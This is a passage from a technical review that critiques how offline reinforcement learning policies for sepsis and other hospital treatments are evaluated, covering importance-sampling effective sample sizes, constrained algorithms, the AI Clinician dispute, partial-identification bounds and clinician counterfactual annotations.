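The reward is also a concern because at every step it is 1 divided by an organ failure score that runs from 0 to 24. Lowering the score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while lowering it from 12 to 11 raises it by 0.008. The reported 51% gain in reward could therefore come largely from patients who were nearly well.

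Yan and colleagues present proofs that a policy within the limits stays in the supported region with high probability, and that its simulated value is close to its true value. The first result depends on the boundary lying inside the truly supported region. In the theorem, the chance of failure is at most exp(−2*N*²*g*), where *N* is the number of records and *g* is the gap between two tolerances for leaving records outside, but the proof gives exp(−2*Ng*²). With a gap of 0.01, 95% confidence requires 13 records by the first formula and about 15,000 by the second. The data contain enough records for either, but the second formula also assumes that the records are independent, and decisions about the same patient are not independent. The proof also infers that the learned region lies inside an ideal one because its volume is smaller, but a smaller region can lie partly or wholly outside a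 larger one.

The second result needs far more data than the sepsis records provide. It assumes that the records reach some minimum density everywhere in the supported region, an assumption that Yan and colleagues call strong in general. Its error bound contains the term √(log(1/δ) / (*Nh*²⁸)), where *N* is the number of records, δ is the accepted chance of failure and *h* is the width over which the estimate averages neighbouring records. The exponent is 28 because the 13 state variables count twice, once for the current state and once for the next, and the two doses add 2. With *h* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.5 would take about 3 billion records, and the sepsis data have fewer than 400,000. The theorem describes what happens as data grow without limit and offers no practical assurance about this policy.

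### What the limits did in recent comparisons

Constraining the algorithm did not produce a better policy in the stroke registry. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* compared CQL, BCQ, IQL, plain imitation of clinicians and a method based on sequence prediction, all with the same reward. CQL's estimated gain over clinicians ranged from −0.0088 to +0.0025 across five values of α from 0.5 to 8, with no trend, and the interval for each value included zero. BCQ gained 0.0081 (interval −0.0027 to 0.0188), while IQL did worse than clinicians (−0.0117). All these estimates are far below the gain of 0.167 that patients would notice.

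The limits did not prevent a small effective sample size either. CQL with α = 4, the study's main setting, matched 61.5% of treatment choices in the full registry. If the two decisions were independent and the rate were the same among the 44,894 patients in the main analysis, about 17,000 of them would match at both. Yet the ESS was only 93.6, so most of the loss probably came from unequal weights. A penalty also does not enforce medical guidelines, so rules such as never giving antiplatelet drugs alone to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had to override the learned policy in 6% of cases.

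It can be hard to tell whether a constraint helped, because evaluation methods give conflicting results. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained CQL and an unconstrained Q-learning algorithm on MIMIC-IV, with a reward that weighted survival and a short stay equally. CQL scored well above the unconstrained algorithm under WIS (0.883 against 0.664) but slightly below it under FQE (0.546 against 0.571).

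The WIS figures look unreliable. When Bansal and Sharma shifted the weight from a short stay to survival, the value of the imitation policy fell steadily from 0.904 to 0.045, but CQL's value stayed at 0.883 and the unconstrained algorithm's stayed at 0.664. A fixed policy's value can stay constant only if its average scores for survival and for length of stay are the same. A few heavily weighted patients with matching scores would produce this pattern, but the paper reports no ESS to check this.

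Simulators avoid this problem because they reveal each policy's true value. In *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CQL and IQL had nearly identical average returns, 54.4 and 54.1, on EpiCare, a simulated benchmark for treatment over time. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CQL policies for individual patients gave the lowest organ failure scores, but CQL policies for groups of similar patients did worse than a single policy for everyone. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III.

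Adding a second limit can help where the data are fragmented. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* added a pessimistic penalty to IQL, which raised the score on a simulated hopping robot by more than 18 points and cut the variation between random starts to about a quarter. On steadier robot tasks, the penalty made no clear difference. Hospital records are probably closer to the fragmented case, but a robot benchmark can't establish that.

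The choice of behaviour model also affects how well a filter works. The nine Sun and Tang policies that fell below their ESS cutoff came from BCQ with a neural network as the filter. When the filter used nearest neighbours, the model they also used for every evaluation, only 2 of 16 policies fell below the cutoff. A treatment can pass the network's filter and still be rare among the most similar recorded patients.

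When learned and evaluated at the same step size, the network's policies had a much higher ESS than the nearest-neighbour policies, at 160 with 1-hour steps and 431 with 8-hour steps. Most failures came when Sun and Tang evaluated a policy at a step size other than the one used in training, where a filter set for records at one step size no longer describes records at the other. Even the filtered policies distributed treatments very differently from clinicians, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit their clinical use.

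## Should a learned policy stay close to what clinicians do?

Gottesman and colleagues argue that a learned policy should stay close to what clinicians do. They advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians gave often enough to evaluate, and then to prefer policies that resemble the clinicians' own. In their view, old records won't reveal an excellent policy that no clinician ever tried, but can show which existing decisions turned out best. An algorithm could therefore help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". They expect current algorithms to suggest small changes that are worth exploring further.

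### What a close policy can gain

A policy that changes few decisions usually prevents few deaths. Suppose a recommendation would cut mortality from 20% to 15% if clinicians always followed it, and that following it half the time gives half the benefit. For the earlier example of 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each and 70% agreement, the trade-off is:

| Policy follows the recommendation | Fall in mortality | Standard error of the fall | ESS |
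|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 points | 6.5 points | 37 |
| Half the time | 2.5 points | 1.1 points | 1,027 |
| 10% of the time | 0.5 points | 0.15 points | 3,647 |

The standard errors are for the difference between the policy and the clinicians on the same patients, and assume the weights are unrelated to outcomes. These records are enough to detect the benefit at 10%, which is one death prevented per 200 patients, but not the benefit of the full recommendation, even though it is the largest.

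Moving the policy even closer to what clinicians do would barely make its benefit easier to detect, because the benefit and its standard error would shrink at almost the same rate. With a single decision per stay, they shrink at exactly the same rate, so moving closer doesn't help. It helps only when a stay involves many decisions.

A policy with a high ESS can, in principle, still offer a large benefit. If 10% of patients received a drug that killed all of them, a policy of never giving it would keep 90% of the sample and could cut mortality from 20% to 10%. But clinicians would probably notice a mistake that large without an algorithm.

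### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician departed from practice most visibly by recommending vasopressors nearly twice as often as clinicians gave them. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that nearly two-thirds of the patients had received no vasopressors and so did not need its advice. They also worried that it would give these drugs to patients with normal blood pressure.

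In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues rejected the assumption that doctors are the gold standard. Their original paper had started from evidence that current use of fluids and vasopressors probably harms some patients. The reply also cited a 2019 randomised trial in which earlier vasopressors improved shock control, an outcome distinct from survival. The later ARISE FLUIDS trial found no difference in days alive and out of hospital between earlier vasopressors and more fluid. Neither trial tested the AI Clinician's policy.

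Komorowski and colleagues conceded that importance sampling supports little inference where the learned policy and the clinicians' policy differ, regardless of which chose better treatments. A low ESS is therefore not evidence for either policy, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the treatment.

The two sides also disagreed about a policy of giving no drugs, which scored better than the clinicians in most of Jeter and colleagues' evaluations. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this score reflects only the healthiest patients, and that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. This rules out the simplest version of the bias, but the few patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy could still be unusual in other ways.

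One of their two further defences was that, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the training patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had. The 5% threshold is also very low for judging a whole stay, which averaged about 14 steps. Even if clinicians chose the recommended treatment 30% of the time at every step, only about one 14-step stay in 20 million would match the policy throughout.

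The second defence was a simulation of 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the care clinicians gave, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for care they didn't give.

A patient's chart can sometimes show whether the clinicians or the policy chose the better treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes a method that selects patients whose recorded outcome differs most from the outcomes a sepsis model simulates, so that clinicians can review their full records. In one case, radiology notes from about 12 hours into the stay showed signs of fluid in the lungs, and the reviewers judged the policy's prolonged aggressive treatment unnecessary. The usual sepsis state contains no radiology notes, so an algorithm that relies on it can't use such findings.

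Charts often don't explain why clinicians made a particular decision, however. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had disagreed with a learned policy for low blood pressure (*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*). The notes gave general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions.

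### Advice only where clinicians differ

Zhang and colleagues designed their policy to give advice only where clinicians disagree. They used 15,653 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into hourly steps, and reduced treatment to four options: nothing, fluid, a vasopressor or both. They first learned a measure of similarity between patients, then counted a decision as open if at least 20 very similar patients had received each of two or more options. They grouped the open decisions into 19 *decision regions*, and the policy leaves all other decisions to usual care. They also merged consecutive hours in the same region into a single decision, which shortens the horizon. An earlier version, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), had 33 clusters, the smallest with 13 decision points.

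Three policies learned with different rewards had effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The estimated value was −0.67 for clinicians and between −0.48 and −0.30 for the learned policies. These estimates varied by 0.02 to 0.04 across five bootstrap samples, so the gain is much larger than the sampling error.

There are other reasons to doubt the gain. The reward combines blood pressure with survival, so a gain of 0.37 can't be converted into lives saved. A separate estimate of how much treatment lowers lactate was 0.08 for the learned policies and 0.06 for clinicians, with no uncertainty interval. Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest 5% of the weights, which can raise the ESS.

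Merging the hours may also have favoured policies that treat less. A patient whose blood pressure stays low for six hours has six chances to receive a drug, so short episodes, which are probably milder, are more likely to be labelled "no treatment". The learned policies were slightly more conservative than clinicians, and two of them recommended no treatment in the two regions with the most severe hypotension. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have thought some of these patients could not be saved, and present the recommendation as a question for clinicians to examine.

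Limiting the treatments an algorithm can choose from can make it overuse those that remain. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm control only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The overuse disappeared when the algorithm could also give fluids and vasopressors.

The loop diuretic study by Lee and colleagues leaves most decisions to clinicians in a different way. It covers 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen, with one decision a day, for up to eight days, about whether to give the drug. Their pipeline, PROP-RL, has five steps:

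1. Split the 2015–2018 records into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Compress 243 recorded features with a neural network and cluster the results into between 20 and 160 patient states.
3. Estimate the clinicians' policy as the share of patients in each state who received the drug.
4. Learn policies with a filter on rare treatments and a penalty for uncertainty. Choose the settings by their WIS results across the ten splits, subject to a minimum ESS of 10% of the validation set, then relearn the policy on all the 2015–2018 records.
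5. Evaluate the final policy on the 6,805 stays from 2019.

The policy also defers to clinicians in states where neither choice would change the expected outcome much. None of the policies from the four pipeline versions without this rule reached the minimum ESS.

The final policy has 60 states. It defers in 36 and recommends the clinicians' more common choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommends the drug, which clinicians gave there only about a third of the time. The policy disagrees with clinicians on 21.2% of decisions, slightly less than the 22.9% on which they disagree with one another.

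| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| ESS | 3,168 | 550 |
| Mortality under clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Fall in points (95% interval) | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

For all stays, the interval just includes zero, though Lee and colleagues call the improvement significant based on a one-sided test (*P* = 0.03). The fall in the smaller group exceeds its uncertainty, but it is not a separate finding. It amounts to about 34 deaths among 2,152 stays, compared with about 35 for all stays, so nearly the whole benefit comes from two states. With an ESS of 550, the 2.2% is based on the equivalent of about 12 deaths. Patients can also enter these states partway through a stay, so the drug could change who reaches them, and a comparison within the group does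 not account for this.

### The number of permitted options

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) describes a simpler design that does not use reinforcement learning. Fitted decision trees group patients by how clinicians treated them, and the policy allows only the *k* treatments that clinicians chose most often in each group. One version chooses among these in proportion to how often clinicians did, and another chooses the one with the best average outcome.

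They tested both versions on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Most patients had six decisions, one for each 4-hour period, and the test set had 2,297 patients. The clinicians' policy had a value of 71.6 on the usual scale from −100 to +100.

| Options allowed (*k*) | Picks as often as clinicians do: value | ESS | Picks the best average outcome: value | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 64 | 74.1 | 64 |
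| 2 | 74.6 | 278 | 80.7 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 629 | 85.3 | 6.9 |

Allowing more options has opposite effects in the two versions. If the policy copies the clinicians' proportions, each extra option brings it closer to current practice, and allowing all 25 would recover the clinicians' policy. If it picks by outcome, each extra option makes it more likely to depart from practice because a few patients survived by luck. In that version, the estimated value rises as the ESS falls. A policy of random treatment had the highest estimated value, 97.9, with an ESS of 1.6.

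None of the sepsis gains clearly exceeds its uncertainty. The most precise estimate, at *k* = 3, corresponds to a fall in mortality of about 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. The ranges Matsson and colleagues report cover the middle half of their results over 50 random splits, so they are much narrower than 95% intervals would be.

The result for rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, is stronger. It comes from 1,565 patients starting their first biologic or similarly targeted drug, with eight classes of treatment and typically four decisions over two years. Always choosing the most common treatment improved the average disease activity score by about 1.8 points over current practice. On this score, the threshold between low and moderate disease is 10. The ESS was 406 out of about 780, and the results for the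 policy and for clinicians barely varied across the 50 splits, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confounding is a more likely explanation. Patients often stay on the same drug from one visit to the next, usually because it is working. Patients who always received the most common treatment would then do better than average even if changing drugs did no harm. The state includes recent disease activity, but a doctor may also know about side effects or a recent flare. The estimated gain shrank as *k* rose from 1 to 3, which is equally consistent with confounding and with a real benefit from standardising care.

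A policy that recommends several options also needs a clinician to choose among them. Gottesman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because clinicians can use their own judgement. But the policy's estimated value holds only if clinicians who see the shortlist keep choosing among its options in the same proportions as they do now.

### Ranking a language model's suggestions

The sepsis policy from Pei and colleagues has a similar setting, *N*. They trained a language model to predict clinicians' doses. At each decision, the policy samples *N* doses from the model and picks the best using a separate value estimate, which favours doses on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. With *N* = 1, the policy imitates clinicians. Larger values give the outcome data more influence, but no treatment can become more than *N* times as likely as under the language model.

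That limit is loose over a whole stay. If the model spreads its predictions over many treatments, the mean squared ratio between the policy and the imitation model approaches *N*²/(2*N* − 1) at each decision, which is 1.33 for *N* = 2 and 4.27 for *N* = 8. Over 10 decisions, the effective sample size (ESS) could fall to as little as 6% of the sample for *N* = 2 and about one two-millionth for *N* = 8. The limit also applies only to the distance from the imitation model, and a similar model had an ESS problem when Pei and colleagues compared it with the clinicians' estimated behaviour.

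They used *N* = 8 for their main policy and evaluated it on 500 patients. Values run from −1 to +1:

| Policy | Gain over clinicians, doubly robust (95% interval) | Gain, FQE | ESS | Largest patient's share of the weight | Ratios that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 suggestions | +0.214 (0.091 to 0.300) | +0.118 | 1.9 | 67% | 47% |
| Language model without training on clinicians' doses | −0.485 (−0.950 to 0.341) | −0.259 | 2.1 | 63% | 89% |
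| Method similar to the AI Clinician's | −1.183 (−1.360 to 0.437) | +0.079 | 1.0 | 100% | 18% |
| Random doses | −2.165 (−2.664 to 0.170) | −0.172 | 1.0 | 99% | 1% |

The main policy's interval excludes zero, but the low ESS gives little reason to trust that result. A weighted average with an ESS of 1.9 would have a standard error of about 0.46, more than twice the gain, and the regression in a doubly robust estimator removes only part of that error. The agreement with FQE is also limited support, because both estimates use the same regression.

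The result with *N* = 4 is another reason for doubt. The doubly robust value was 0.977, but discounting would limit it to about 0.92 if every patient survived and stays lasted as long as those recorded. At the Beijing hospital, where Pei and colleagues mixed the learned policy with the clinicians' policy to maintain the ESS, the gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

### Errors that clinicians share

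The main objection to keeping a policy close to what clinicians do is that it preserves their mistakes. If clinicians all give too much fluid, their records contain no patients who received less, and a policy that stays close will also give too much. Following the majority can make care worse. Suppose 70% of clinicians choose a treatment with 20% mortality and the other 30% choose one with 15%. Average mortality is 18.5%, and always following the majority would raise it to 20%.

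This objection is weaker against designs that choose by outcome among the treatments clinicians already use. In the same example, the records of the 30% show that their treatment works better, and a policy that follows them at a single decision keeps about 30% of the sample. The diuretic policy did this in its two unusual states, where it recommended the drug that a third of clinicians gave. A policy can therefore correct a mistake that most clinicians make, as long as enough of them avoid it. If none of them avoid it, a policy further from practice might be better, but the records could not show that.

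Confounding is harder to answer, because clinicians may treat apparently similar patients differently for reasons missing from the records. The diuretic result could arise this way even if the drug had no effect on survival. Suppose 20% of the patients in the two states are frail in a way that the records miss, and 13% of them die, compared with 1.5% of the others. Suppose also that clinicians give the drug to 10% of the frail patients and 40% of the others. They would then treat 34% of patients, and mortality would be 3.8% among all patients and 2.2% among treated ones. These figures almost exactly match those that Lee and colleagues report.

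The hidden factor would have to raise the risk of death almost ninefold and cut the chance of treatment to a quarter. The 243 recorded features would probably reflect some of that frailty, so confounding this severe seems unlikely. Weaker confounding could still explain part of the gain.

Researchers sometimes summarise this risk with an *E-value*, which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reported an E-value of 18.4 for the gain of 0.0101 estimated when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. An E-value that high would normally mean that only an extraordinarily strong factor could explain the gain, yet the gain faded when the study removed prognosis from the reward. According to the study, this is because an E-value does not cover confounding within the reward.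 The study also calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its standard error. The E-value would therefore rise with more patients even if the gain stayed the same, which makes it a poor measure of how strong a hidden factor would have to be.

Confounding is easier to investigate when a policy stays close to what clinicians do, because there are few disagreements to check. In the two states where the diuretic policy departs from clinicians' majority choice, the 2019 records contain 2,940 decisions, and clinicians withheld the drug in about 1,900 of them. Doctors could read a sample of those charts and look for reasons to withhold the drug that the state leaves out, although the notes may be as uninformative as those that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. This check is impractical for a policy that disagrees with clinicians on most decisions in hundreds of states.

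## What can be learned about treatments that clinicians rarely gave?

Patient records hold little evidence about treatments that clinicians rarely gave, but they still put bounds on how well a policy that uses those treatments would perform. In the earlier example of a policy that makes an unsupported decision for 30% of patients, overall survival could be anywhere from about 60%, if all those patients died, to about 90%, if none did.

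Reporting this range instead of a single estimate is called *partial identification*. More records of the same practice do not narrow the range, because its width depends on how many patients the policy would give an untried treatment. Only further assumptions or a new kind of data can narrow it.

### Two ways to fill the gaps in a benchmark

ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark simulator built from MIMIC-III, lets researchers calculate any policy's value exactly. It has 713 patient states and the usual 25 treatments. Its developers estimated which states a treatment leads to only if clinicians had given it more than 20 times in the starting state. Of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, 2,238 met that threshold, so the developers had to invent outcomes for the other 87%. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (November 2026) examined how much these invented outcomes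 matter.

By default, ICU-Sepsis uses the *mean rule*, which gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common treatments in the same state. Its software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which any rare treatment kills the patient. When treatments are chosen at random, 78% of simulated patients survive under the mean rule and 1% under the terminate rule. The 78% matches the survival rate under the clinicians' own choices because the mean rule replaces every unusual dose with an average of the usual ones.

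The study proved that the terminate rule gives a lower bound on a policy's value, whatever the rare treatments do. Until a patient first receives a rare treatment, every assumption about the effects of rare treatments gives the same results. After that, the worst possible outcome is death and the best is certain survival. The highest possible value is therefore the lower bound plus the share of patients who ever receive a rare treatment.

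The mean rule gives a tighter upper bound if giving a rare treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is on average no better for the patient than the state's common treatments. The study calls this assumption *no hidden benefit*. In the proof, the difference between two ways of filling the gaps is a sum over the rare treatments. Each term multiplies how often patients receive the treatment by how much their prospects after it differ between the two ways. Under the assumption, no term can raise the true value above the mean rule's value.

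| Policy | Patients who ever receive a rare treatment | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, common treatments only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, any treatment | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

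### One comparison worked through

The study *certifies* that one policy is better than another if the first policy's lower bound is above the second policy's upper bound. In the table, the BCQ policy that can use only common treatments has a value of 0.8034 under every rule. The BCQ policy that can use any treatment has a value between 0.7050 and 0.8015 if rare treatments have no hidden benefit, so the study certifies the restricted policy as better under that assumption.

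Without the assumption, the unrestricted version could reach 0.8382, and the certificate fails. The study measures the fragility of such a claim as the share of the largest possible hidden benefit that would overturn it. Here the largest possible benefit is 0.8382 − 0.8015 = 0.0367 and the margin is 0.0019, so about 5% of that benefit, or two extra survivors per 1,000 patients, would be enough to overturn the claim. The best policy using only common treatments beats the unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, because its 0.875 is above the 0.838 that the unrestricted BCQ could reach at most.

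The study made such comparisons among 50 policies learned from each of 50 simulated datasets. It could certify 72.9% of all pairs with the assumption and 53.5% without it, but almost all of those pairs compare two policies that never use rare treatments. Among pairs in which at least one policy uses them, it could certify 46.3% with the assumption and only 6.6% without it. Half of the claims that needed the assumption would fail if the hidden benefit were 9% of its possible maximum.

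The "no hidden benefit" assumption holds if clinicians avoid a treatment because it harms patients. But researchers who propose a policy far from current practice usually hope that some neglected treatment works better, and the assumption rules that out. Without the assumption, the study could not certify any policy as better than the clinicians, or even better than random treatment.

The bounds are also wider than necessary for the clinicians' own policy. They run from 0.416 to 0.892, although a little over 20% of such patients died, which puts the clinicians' true value near 0.78. The benchmark loses this information because it discards the outcomes of treatments given 20 times or fewer in a state.

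### Certified claims where the truth is known

Nobody knows the true effects of the rare treatments in ICU-Sepsis, so the study repeated the procedure on simulated systems. One was a sepsis simulator with 606 states and 8 treatments. The others were randomly generated decision problems, including some designed so that the rare treatments were better than the common ones.

| Test | Certified claims that were wrong |
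|---|---|
| Sepsis simulator, true effects of common treatments | 0 of 152,237 |
| Random problems, true effects of common treatments | 1.0% |
| Sepsis simulator, effects estimated from simulated records | 10.6% |
| Random problems, effects estimated from simulated records | 9.2% |
| Sepsis simulator, estimated, with diabetes missing from the state | 43.7% |

The absence of wrong claims is less impressive than it looks, because 110,330 of the claims needed no assumption and could not have been wrong. The other 41,907 depended on the assumption, and all were right. Where rare treatments were beneficial by design, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that relied on the assumption were wrong. Claims that would still hold if the hidden benefit were more than half its largest possible size were wrong only 3% of the time, so the fragility measure is a useful warning.

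Real benchmarks resemble the last three rows, because researchers must estimate the effects of common treatments too. Most of the errors in those rows came from comparing two policies that used only common treatments. The bounds cannot help with these errors, since each policy's value stays the same however the gaps are filled. When the study rigorously allowed for estimation error, the intervals covered 94% to 100% of the possible range, and the study could not certify any pair.

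Even a correct certificate only ranks the candidate policies. In one version of the sepsis simulator, the simulated doctors almost never gave antibiotics. When the study used the true effects of the common treatments, every certified claim was correct. But the best policy limited to those treatments had an average value of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the best possible policy reached 0.44. The interval method did not show that giving antibiotics would improve results.

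### Bounds from similar patients

Another way to narrow the range is to assume that similar patients respond similarly to the same treatment. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, limit how quickly the average outcome can change from one patient to the next. If *d* is the distance between two patients and *L* the limit, their expected outcomes under a treatment can differ by at most *L* × *d*. For a patient *i* of a kind that never received the treatment, the expected outcome is then at least

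maxⱼ [ μ̂(*x*ⱼ) − *L* × *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ]

where *j* runs over patients of kinds that sometimes received it and μ̂ is the average outcome estimated for them. The upper bound is the smallest value of μ̂(*x*ⱼ) + *L* × *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Suppose a policy gives one treatment to everyone. Clinicians gave it to some of the patients with severity scores of 3 and 5, and 90% and 80% of those treated survived. Each of these groups makes up 35% of all patients. The other 30% have a score of 7 and never received the treatment. If survival with the treatment changes by at most 5 percentage points per point of severity, between 70% and 90% of patients with a score of 7 would survive. The policy's overall survival would then be between 80.5% and 86.5%, compared with 59.5% to 89.5% without the assumption. If 80% of patients survive under clinicians' own decisions, the policy is better as long as the assumption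 holds.

With a limit of 6 points instead of 5, the lower bound falls to 79.9% and the conclusion no longer follows. Khan and colleagues recommend first deciding what result would justify using the policy, then finding the largest *L* that still guarantees it and judging whether that *L* is plausible. The records set only a minimum for *L*. In the example, survival falls by 10 points between scores of 3 and 5, so *L* must be at least 5 points, but outcomes could change much faster among patients who never received the treatment.

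This is a serious concern in medicine because clinicians often withhold a treatment when they expect a patient to respond unusually to it, as with large volumes of fluid in end-stage kidney disease. Two patients may then respond very differently even if their other measurements are nearly identical.

Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on the task of choosing news articles for visitors to a web portal, where an earlier randomised experiment had shown how often people clicked. A model that extrapolated overestimated the policy's click rate. With *L* = 1, their intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than intervals computed without a smoothness assumption. However, each visitor had only five measured characteristics and faced a single decision.

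The method would be harder to use for sepsis, where a patient's state summarises 48 variables and most patients are far from one another. Khan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the squared error in estimating such a bound shrinks only as *n* to the power −2/(*d* + 2), where *d* is the number of variables. Halving that error takes about 11 times as much data with five variables and about 33 million times as much with 48. Researchers would have to reduce the state to a few variables that clinicians agree are the relevant ones.

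### Asking clinicians what would have happened

Clinicians can also supply information that the records lack. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose showing clinicians a patient's record and asking how the patient would have done under a different treatment. They call the answer a *counterfactual annotation*. The evaluation is *semi-offline* because it adds human judgement to old records without treating anyone.

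Adding the annotations to the data as extra patients would bias the estimates. Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill and always survive, half are severely ill and always die, and treatment makes no difference. Survival is then 50% under every policy. If clinicians annotate only the mild cases, each mild case appears twice, and estimated survival rises to 67%.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's single share between the treatment the patient received and the annotated alternatives. For one decision, a patient in state *s* who received treatment *a* and had outcome *R* contributes

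*w*ₐ × [π(*a* | *s*) / *b*⁺(*a* | *s*)] × *R* + Σ *w*ₐ′ × [π(*a*′ | *s*) / *b*⁺(*a*′ | *s*)] × *g*(*a*′)

Here *g*(*a*′) is the annotated outcome for an alternative treatment *a*′, and the shares *w* add up to 1. The probability *b*⁺ replaces the clinicians' *b*, and is the average share that information about a treatment receives in that state, whether from patients or from annotations. If clinicians annotate every alternative and all treatments get equal shares, the formula becomes

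π(*a* | *s*) × *R* + Σ π(*a*′ | *s*) × *g*(*a*′)

For example, suppose a policy gives treatment A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A patient who received A and survived scores 100, and a clinician estimates that the average score under B would be 60. The patient contributes 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. For a sequence of decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one. For each annotation, the clinician has to predict the whole outcome from that point on, assuming the patient receives the alternative and every later decision follows the policy.

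Tang and Wiens tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each. A computer generated the annotations, so no clinicians took part. Values could range from −1 to +1:

| Method | Typical error | ESS | Correctly judged better or worse than the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 77 | 76.5% |
| Accurate annotations | 0.013 | 994 | 95.7% |
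| Annotations that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 994 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction estimated from the records | 0.028 | 994 | 90.1% |

The third row is more realistic, because doctors can more easily predict outcomes under ordinary care than under an unfamiliar policy. Random errors did little damage, even when they were much larger than the natural variation between patients' starting prospects.

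The ESS of 994 is the same whether or not the annotations are accurate. With equal shares, each patient's weights add up to 1 at every decision, so the ESS is necessarily close to the full sample size. It no longer measures how many patients received the policy's treatments, so reporting it next to an ordinary ESS would mislead readers.

For a policy that recommends a single treatment in each state, the formula uses the patient's record until the clinician's treatment first differs from the policy's, and uses the annotation for everything after that. Each patient therefore needs at most one annotation, whereas annotating every alternative at every step for 3,855 patients with 13 decisions each would take about 1.2 million. But in the sepsis evaluation that left 25 matching patients, more than 99% of the patients' contributions would depend on a doctor's forecast.

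Errors in the forecasts therefore carry over into the estimate. With equal shares and a single decision, the error carried over is 1 − *b*(*a* | *s*) times the annotators' average error about a treatment. If clinicians chose a treatment 2% of the time and the annotators overrate it by 10 points, the estimate is 9.8 points too high for patients who would receive it under the policy being evaluated, however many records there are. Annotators from the same profession probably share the beliefs that led clinicians to avoid the treatment, and they have little experience of its effects.

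Tang and Wiens advise collecting annotations only after a policy has passed every check on old records. A sensible first test would be to ask clinicians to forecast the outcomes of treatments that some of their colleagues use, because researchers could compare those forecasts with recorded outcomes.

### Running a policy silently

A hospital can also run a policy on current patients without using its advice. Becker's Hospital Review's *'AI Clinician' outperforms physicians in treating sepsis patients* described a plan for the AI Clinician to make recommendations from live records that doctors would not know about or act on. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for the next study, reports that the researchers later tested the system on batches of recent patient data that they showed to off-duty intensive care clinicians. This let them connect the software to live hospital records and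 check the safety of its advice for current British patients.

These steps are necessary because a policy learned from older American records might handle a modern British chart incorrectly. Silent running also shows how often the policy and the clinicians disagree today. But it adds no outcomes for untried treatments, because every patient still receives usual care. If 25 of 3,855 recorded patients matched the policy, 100 new patients in a silent test would, at the same rate, add fewer than one match on average.

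The next step for the AI Clinician was to run it in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units across two groups of NHS hospitals in Britain. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study of the system, sponsored by Imperial College London, with a planned enrolment of 15. A study of that size can show whether the software works and how staff react to it. At about 20% mortality, three deaths would be expected, far too few to show an effect on survival.

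### When patients receive the policy's treatment

In a trial, every patient treated under the policy has a weight of 1, so 100 patients have an ESS of 100 whether each faces one decision or 80. The 3,855 sepsis records yielded an ESS of at most 25, so matching the precision of 100 trial patients would take more than 15,000 such records. The trial patients would also include long stays and severe cases in their natural proportions, unlike the 25, whose stays were short.

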